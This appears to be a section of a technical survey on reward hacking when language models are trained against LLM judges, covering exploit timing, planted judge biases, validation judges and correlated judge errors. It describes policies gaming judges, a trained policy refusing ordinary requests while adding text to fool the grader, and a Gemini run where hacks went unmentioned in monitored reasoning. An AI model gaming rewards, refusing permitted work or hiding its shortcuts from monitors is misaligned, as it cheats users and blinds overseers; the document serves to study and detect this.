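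In the main runs, policies did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Above that level, exploitation began earlier for patterns with higher exposure. Lyu and colleagues' fitted line puts the onset near step 140 for an exposure of 2 and near step 70 for an exposure of 4.

The researchers used ten more runs to test predictions they had recorded before training. In six of these, the policies had only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the finetuning data. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted that the policy would exploit one pattern first, while either the false-positive rate or the starting rate predicted the other. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs. The exploits began within the predicted range of steps, but always earlier than the central estimate.

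In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a developer's patch might. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had originally been exploited first, the policy exploited another one instead, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

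The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.

GRPO's group-relative advantage helps explain this difference. If the judge accepts a fraction *q* of eight responses, each accepted response has the advantage

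$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7 appears because the training software divides by seven, not eight, when it calculates the standard deviation.

| Responses accepted, out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 5 | +0.72 | −1.21 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

On a hard prompt, an empty response that fools the judge may be the only one accepted, which gives it an advantage of 2.47. On an easy prompt, it may be accepted alongside five correct answers, and each of the six then receives 0.54. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard prompts and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard prompts.

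Training also penalizes a failed exploit more on easy prompts. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time. The pattern's average advantage is about +0.9 if the judge accepts 21% of all responses, but slightly below zero if it accepts 64%, in which case training discourages the pattern. Lyu and colleagues combined this average advantage with the policy's starting rate, which raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993.

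Even without the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO omits, an accepted exploit would be worth about twice as much on hard prompts as on easy ones. But difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found a similar condition in *Wrong the Same Way* by studying flaws that affect different numbers of prompts. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, this share fell to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that answer on all the other problems. When it was the same for every problem, the share ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs.

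In their theory, a wrong answer tends to spread when the checker accepts it more often than it accepts the model's answers overall. This condition is not a reliable cut-off, because larger training steps could make even a narrow flaw grow.

### Why exposure does not predict later takeovers

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, but once one exploit has spread, each response is compared with a different group of responses. In two of the Columbia runs, the judge accepted 69% of responses with a stray symbol and 86% of those with a stock opening phrase. It accepted about 22% of the starting policy's responses, so both patterns earned well above the average. The symbol was about four times as common as the phrase and took over first, at step 40 in both runs.

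When most responses in a group consist of the symbol, the group's average acceptance approaches 69%, so the symbol has almost no advantage over the other responses in the group. The opening phrase still has an advantage. It took hold at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced the symbol in both.

In six of the Columbia runs, a second exploit later replaced the first, and each time the second had a higher false-positive rate. But a higher rate is not sufficient, because in another run the pattern with the higher rate disappeared from the policy's output before it could spread. Predicting the second exploit would therefore also require knowing which patterns survive the spread of the first.

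### Discovery and amplification in CHERRL

Empty responses fool judges that compare answers with a key. Judges of open-ended writing have subtler biases, which a policy can exploit while its responses still look useful. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to study these biases one at a time. It uses the language model Qwen3.5-27B as two judges. One grades each response against a rubric, which gives the clean score. The other looks for a single chosen feature and reports whether it is present:

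$$S_{\text{biased}} = S_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

*b* is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, trains only on the biased score, but researchers log both scores so they can see how much of any gain comes from the bonus.

The onset of hacking is the first step at which the biased score exceeds the clean score by a set margin and the feature appears in a set share of the highest-scoring responses. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations, with margins from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and used the step that came up most often.

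The four rewarded features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise and a rigid three-part structure. Each run paired one feature with one of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions or HealthBench for answering health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
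| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Three-part structure | – | No hacking |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | – | No hacking |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to accompany good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means no association. If 10% of successful responses and 18% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.5.

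Within each dataset, exploitation began later for features with lower odds ratios. Training rewards good responses, so features that often appear in them become more common even without a bonus. Self-praise appeared more often in poor responses, so rewarding the clean score discouraged it. The fastest exploit, which began at step 68, closely resembled the warm closing line in the wine-stain example.

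The evidence for this relation comes from only six runs, and small differences in the odds ratio mean little. For example, the ratio for the word bias on HealthBench was 0.78 over the first 30 steps and 0.91 over the first 60. But the gap between self-praise and the other features is too large for such noise to explain.

Wang and colleagues suggest that hacking did not appear in the other two runs because the features were too rare in those settings. For example, a policy following technical instructions rarely ends a response with a blessing. They think longer training might have produced hacking there too, but they did not test this.

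A bias that appears late can still spread quickly. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the feature grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the three-part structure, which appeared earlier than self-praise but spread much more slowly.

This is probably because the structure was hard for this policy to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the structure and at least 95% of the time with the others. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 helped the policy find the bias sooner, moving the onset for the structure from step 316 to step 262. It did not help the policy learn the structure faster, since the share of top-scoring responses with the structure still took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

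Learning to exploit the judge also made the policy worse at the work the rubric was meant to reward. Training on the clean score alone raised the policy's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The clean score also comes from a language model and may contain biases that nobody added. In a small check by two of the researchers, it differed from their own grades by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also used the logs to test an agent that searches for the point where hacking begins.

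### How the two accounts fit together

Lyu and colleagues explain the timing of an exploit by how often the policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. The CHERRL results show that the response's real quality is also a factor. In the maths experiment, an exploit contained no work, so the judge had no real quality to reward. In open-ended writing, a response can contain both useful work and a feature that the judge overrates.

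A feature that accompanies lower quality, such as self-praise, therefore keeps only part of its bonus, as in the earlier example of a confident claim replacing an honest caveat. Both accounts are consistent with the rule that a pattern's rate of spread depends on how often the policy produces it and how much more reward it earns than competing responses. The Columbia score that includes average advantage has this form, but neither study tested it on open-ended writing.

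An experiment at ETH Zurich supports the same rule. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell more when the product of the word's starting frequency and its average advantage was larger. A word that triggered the reward only half the time had too small an advantage for the model to exploit it.

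The harm also depended on what the model wrote along with the word. When the word was a polite opening, the model mostly added it to sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

For the biases in the first table, this reasoning suggests that a policy is more likely to exploit length and formatting than strange phrases that almost always fool a judge. Ordinary responses already vary in length and layout, so the policy can learn from those differences from the first step, whereas a strange phrase has no effect until the policy happens to write it.

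Developers can measure exposure before training, using about 4,000 samples from the starting policy and a test of the judge. Wang and colleagues calculated the odds ratio from the first 60 steps of training, and in one run hacking began only eight steps later.

The policies in all these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers planted part of the problem. Lyu and colleagues planted habits in the policy, though the judges' weaknesses were real. Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the judge and relied on the policy's own habits. Gupta and Joshi count CHERRL among the results that rest on a single run per setting or a single pairing of policy and judge. They also found that 44 of 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, as Lyu's and Wang's studies did.

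Policies also find exploits that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten repeated runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that, during reinforcement learning, began putting increasingly complex code into its output until the judge wrongly accepted the result. This trick was not among the 14 patterns in the Columbia study, and a developer can calculate exposure only for patterns on its list.

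## The frozen validation judge and what it detects

A policy can appear to improve on questions it has never seen without learning anything about them. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The training judge, GPT-4o, checked each response against a reference answer. The same judge also graded the policy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. The SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more.

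Su checked this result by searching the responses for the reference answers. On a fixed sample of 150 questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of responses correct at the end of training, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so the policy's knowledge had not improved. A text search can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but it would do so both before and after training. Su does not explain why GPT-4o's score on this sample was so much lower than the 95% on the training curve.

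The policy had learned a style of longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented "Key context" sections. GPT-4o graded the same responses five times and gave 95–97% of them the same grade each time, so its errors were consistent. Su also had GPT-4o add this kind of formatting to the original model's answers without changing their content, which raised that model's SimpleQA score from 5.3% to 17.3%. Twelve of Su's 16 runs used GPT-4o's verdicts on HotpotQA for at least part of the reward, but only this run exploited the weakness.

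As in the wine-stain example, new questions could not reveal the exploit while the same judge graded the answers. Some researchers still test with new questions and the same judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a run in which the training judge also graded the held-out examples, and the researchers used those grades to help choose a checkpoint. The paper acknowledges that it has no measurements of the judge's agreement with people or another judge. Su later switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and saw no further reward hacking, but used the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a style that fooled it would raise both scores.

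### Setting up the comparison

Most preference tasks have no reference answer to search for, so developers need a second judge. A practical procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a validation judge from a different model family than the training judge, and preferably a stronger model.
2. Fix its version, prompt, rubric and sampling settings. If a company hosts the model, grade a few saved responses again at each checkpoint to check that the judge has not changed.
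3. Fix a set of prompts that training does not use. Choose a comparison model, usually the starting model, and save its responses to those prompts.
4. At each checkpoint, have the policy answer the prompts, and ask both judges to compare its answers with the saved ones. Present each pair in both orders, and count half a win if a judge's two verdicts conflict.
5. Plot each judge's win rate for the policy against the number of training steps.
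6. Decide before training starts which pattern in the two curves will stop it.

Judging each pair of responses in both orders cancels a judge's preference for one position. If a judge always picks the first of two equally good responses, the policy's win rate is 100% when its response comes first and 0% when it comes second, which average to the correct 50%.

A different model family reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli uses a standard formula to convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective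 number of independent votes among *k* judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges would be worth 1.7. A test on pairwise preferences gave a similar result, 2.0 votes for nine judges. A validation judge may therefore share some of the training judge's blind spots, which makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than it looks.

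### Reading the two curves

The table gives invented results for five checkpoints compared with the starting model on 2,000 prompts. Both win rates would be 50% before training.

| Step | Training judge's win rate | Validation judge's win rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 56% | 2 |
| 200 | 66% | 61% | 5 |
| 300 | 73% | 63% | 10 |
| 400 | 79% | 59% | 20 |
| 500 | 84% | 54% | 30 |

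With this many prompts, a difference of up to about three points between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance. A reasonable rule is to stop when the validation judge's win rate has been more than three points below its best at two checkpoints in a row while the gap has kept growing. In this example, the developer would stop at step 500 and return to the checkpoint from step 300. Requiring the gap to grow separates reward hacking from other failures that lower both judges' win rates, such as unstable training.

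A growing gap alone is a poor reason to stop, because random errors in the validation judge also produce one. If the true win rate is *W* and the judge reverses a random fraction *e* of its verdicts, it reports

$$W_{\text{observed}} = e + (1 - 2e)\,W$$

If the training judge's win rates were exactly right and the validation judge reversed 20% of its verdicts at random, the validation win rate would be 64% at step 300, so random error could explain almost the whole ten-point gap there. But at step 400 it would be 67%, not the 59% in the table. Random errors at a constant rate can make the validation curve rise more slowly, but it would still rise while the policy was improving.

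In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found this pattern in real training runs. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same responses to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health questions with rubrics written by physicians. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for grading every training response. The scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72% while Claude's declined, and the gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In a similar run on science questions, the score Claude gave fell about 22 points from its peak.

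Yang and colleagues interpret only the change in the gap, because a judge that is equally strict with every response lowers its whole curve without changing the curve's shape. They acknowledge that the two curves cannot rule out a bias against a particular feature. For example, if the validation judge penalizes long answers and the policy's answers grow longer, the judge's scores will fall even if readers welcome the extra detail. The researchers therefore also examined the responses, which had become more uniform and template-like late in training.

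*SeekJudge* (2026) measures this change for agents that operate a computer by subtracting the rise in the pass rate under a rule-based test from the rise under the training judge. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points under one judge and by 5.1 under the rule-based test, which left 25.0 points unconfirmed. For the paper's own judge, 4.2 points were unconfirmed. A third judge was 16.9 points stricter than the rule-based test at the start and 13.9 points stricter at the end, so about three points of its rise were also unconfirmed, even though it never looked too generous.

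The validation judge can also examine the responses that training favoured most. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects the cases in which the trained policy's response received a higher training reward than the starting model's, then reports the share of those responses that a separate judge classifies as hacking. A high share means that the exploit itself is raising the reward.

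### Keeping the validation judge out of training

Goodhart's law also applies to the measurements that developers use to check a policy. For example, developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is taking forbidden shortcuts. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it documented a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning as well.

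Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46.

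In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A validation judge is no longer an independent check if its verdicts enter the reward. Averaging its scores with the training judge's might produce a better reward, but the policy would then learn to satisfy both judges, and the developer would need a third to measure the result. The verdicts can also reach the policy indirectly if developers use them to filter training data, label pairs for DPO or rewrite the training judge's rubric whenever the two judges disagree.

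Choosing checkpoints by their validation win rates causes the same leak, but more slowly. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has an independent sampling error of 1.1 points, about the size expected with 2,000 prompts. The highest of the 20 win rates will be about two points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this error but not the judge's biases. If the checkpoints come from runs with different settings, the chosen one may be the one whose style the validation judge overrates.

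Each choice made using the validation judge gives the policy little information about that judge. Picking one checkpoint out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, while reinforcement learning uses a verdict on every response. But the information accumulates when a team compares hundreds of runs with the same validation judge and starts each project from the settings that scored highest in the previous one. The stopping rule above also makes such a choice, since it returns to the checkpoint that the validation judge rated highest.

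Developers can limit the damage by reserving another judge and a set of unused prompts for a single final test, or by asking people to compare the final candidates. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report results for both the best and the final checkpoint, so readers can see how much a result depends on the choice of checkpoint.

### Weak and strong training judges against a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three validation judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to find out what a policy was being rewarded for. At the data company Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They did two training runs per subject, one with GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

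Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel applied the same rubrics to the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

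*w* is a criterion's weight in the rubric. *N* is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and *J* is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. If a policy gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

| | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
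| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

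Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise because the policy is running out of real improvements, even if it gains no more undeserved credit than before. The HealthBench results are therefore important, though they cover only the medical runs. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded those answers against different rubrics, and the scores it gave to the weak-judge runs fell after step 200. In the medical setting with the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose by a similar amount, about 25 points, for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

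Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, for instance by listing treatments without explaining them. In 35%, the training judge gave credit for something the response only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic instead of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training.

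The panel's accuracy limits these findings. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels per subject. They used macro-F1, which scores "pass" and "fail" labels separately, accounting for missed cases and false alarms, and averages the two scores. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and the strong training judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credit in the strong judge's runs.

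Mahmoud and colleagues consider their exploitation rates lower bounds because a criterion counts only if all three judges reject it. OpenAI developed both GPT-5.4 and the two training judges. If GPT-5.4 shares one of the training judges' blind spots, the resulting exploits do not count. The study had only one training run per setting, so it cannot show how much the results would vary between runs.

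### Errors in the rubric

A *judge error* occurs when a judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet. A *rubric error* occurs when the criteria, even if applied correctly, favour a response that is worse overall. Using a different judge with the same rubric exposes judge errors, and using the same judge without the rubric exposes rubric errors.

For the second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues used the policy trained on medical questions with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the starting model's response on 78.4%. The models judged each pair in both orders and rated each response from 1 to 7.

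| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer therefore has more chances to earn credit and loses little for its mistakes. Over training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. The researchers did not train a policy on a more balanced rubric, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

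How strongly the judges preferred the starting model also depends on their instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The preference was much weaker on HealthBench questions. Among the 718 prompts where both forms of judging produced a majority winner, the judges without a rubric chose the starting model on 57%. Establishing which responses patients or doctors prefer would require human comparisons.

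A stronger training judge still helped. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But a validation judge that uses the training rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out, however accurately it grades. Developers who train on rubrics therefore also need comparisons in which the validation judge is not given the rubrics.

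### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a stopping signal that needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric *C* in the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable each response was under the same policy, with and without the rubric:

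$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of response *y* to prompt *x*. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, Δ rises to −0.11. A value near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric.

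This is useful only if the responses written with the rubric stay good throughout training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 out of 1, while the policy's ordinary responses never scored above 0.38.

In the four main runs, Δ followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, Δ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it never indicated that training should stop. With the 32-billion-parameter policy, Δ peaked 75 steps before the panel's score, but the panel's score at that point was already almost as high as its peak.

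The signal cannot detect rubric errors, because its target is responses written with the rubric. Under the strong judge, Δ kept rising toward zero until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model's responses when judging without the rubric.

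## When the validation judge is fooled as well

A validation judge reveals reward hacking only when the policy's exploits don't fool it. If an exploit works equally well on the training judge and the validation judge, their scores rise together and the policy appears to be improving.

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University observed this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

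Some judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores (distillation), then used GRPO to reward them for scores close to gpt-oss-120b's.

Each judge then supplied the reward used to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

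Non-reasoning training judges of every size gave rising scores, usually reaching the maximum of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell sharply. With larger judges, the fall came later and from a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty with the largest judge did not prevent the fall.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both sets of scores kept rising. The gpt-oss-120b scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. Only the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced policies whose gpt-oss-120b scores fell during training, and the decline was milder than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

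The researchers found the reason for the high scores by reading the responses. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B was refusing ordinary requests without justification and adding text that misled the grader into approving the refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 responses they examined.

The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. In creative writing it scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and behind o3 (92.4%). On the harder technical prompts, which use a different baseline model, it scored 39.1%. These scores include the benchmark's adjustment for style, which did not remove the exploit's advantage.

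### Similar agreement, very different policies

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched gpt-oss-120b's on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
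| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, and lower on average than with full reasoning |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |

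The judge with the highest agreement used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, and training with it led to ordinary reward hacking that gpt-oss-120b detected. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge had slightly lower agreement than the undistilled 8-billion-parameter one, but only the policies trained with the distilled judge kept improving as judged by gpt-oss-120b.

Longer reasoning also helped. The judges in the last two rows wrote an average of 200 and 43 tokens before scoring, compared with 982 for the full version. Policies trained against a Qwen3-4B that had not been finetuned as a judge improved little in gpt-oss-120b's scores, although Qwen3-4B's own scores for them rose quickly.

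Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge needed access to the evaluator's reasoning to produce policies that the evaluator rates highly. But they measured success by the score from gpt-oss-120b, which the highest-scoring policies had learned to deceive. A higher score could therefore come from better responses or from more effective deception. Distillation probably raised scores because a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b also inherits its weaknesses, so an exploit found against one works on the other.

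Judges that compare two responses gave a similar result. After finetuning, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs, and its non-reasoning counterpart on 90.0%. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to o3 on both, again by adding text that misled the grader.

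### Why judges share errors

Distillation cannot be the only cause of shared errors, because models with no known connection also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

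Models from the same company agreed more often in their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing a weak validation judge with a stronger one may therefore reduce errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may coincide with those of a strong training judge.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, a cheaper kind of grader, make correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but the evidence does not rule out others. Both kinds of model may read rubrics too literally, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

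Judges also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured resemblance by how often two models made the same mistakes, after adjusting for their accuracy. In the study, nine judges marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Every judge gave models that resembled it higher scores than their accuracy explained, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This bias matters for a validation judge because training may make the policy more similar to that judge.

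A policy can pick up such a resemblance from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) finetuned small "student" models on responses written by one of three "teachers" (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3), then had the same three teachers judge the students. Their preference leakage score measures how much better two students do when judged by their own teachers than by each other's. If each student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other's, the score is 20%.

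For students based on Qwen-2.5-14B, the score averaged 27.9% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini. If two students were equally good, this score would mean that each won about 64% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 36% of those judged by the other's. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, the score was only 1.7%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the models involved. The bias grew with the share of training data from the related model.

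A validation judge from a different model family than the training judge may still favour the policy if the validation judge's family wrote the responses used earlier in supervised finetuning. This bias can grow during training if the style the policy learned from those responses becomes more common in its outputs.

### How much a second judge adds

The value of a second judge depends on both judges' error rates and on the correlation between their errors. Suppose the training judge wrongly accepts a fraction *e*₁ of bad responses and the validation judge wrongly accepts a fraction *e*₂. If the correlation between these errors is φ, the fraction of bad responses that both judges accept is

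$$P(\text{both}) = e_1 e_2 + \phi\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the addition from correlation. Dividing by *e*₁ gives the chance that a response that deceived the training judge also deceives the validation judge:

$$P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) = e_2 + \phi\sqrt{\frac{(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}{e_1}}$$

When both error rates equal *e*, this simplifies to *e* + φ(1 − *e*). With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured among nine judges, the validation judge misses 51% of the training judge's errors and catches 49%. An independent judge with the same error rate would catch 80%.

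The table shows the share of the training judge's errors that a validation judge would catch if the training judge's error rate is 20%.

| Validation judge's error rate | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 49% | 32% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 67% | 54% |

At a correlation of 0.39, halving the validation judge's error rate helps about as much as halving the correlation. Accuracy and independence are therefore both worth looking for, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest they are hard to find together.

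Training also makes the validation judge less reliable, even though its verdicts never enter the reward. Suppose both judges initially accept 20% of bad responses, and training raises the training judge's rate to 90%. If the newly common responses are a random sample of the bad responses that the training judge accepts, the validation judge's error rate rises by φ times as much, where φ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. At φ = 0.39, it rises 27 points, from 20% to 47%.

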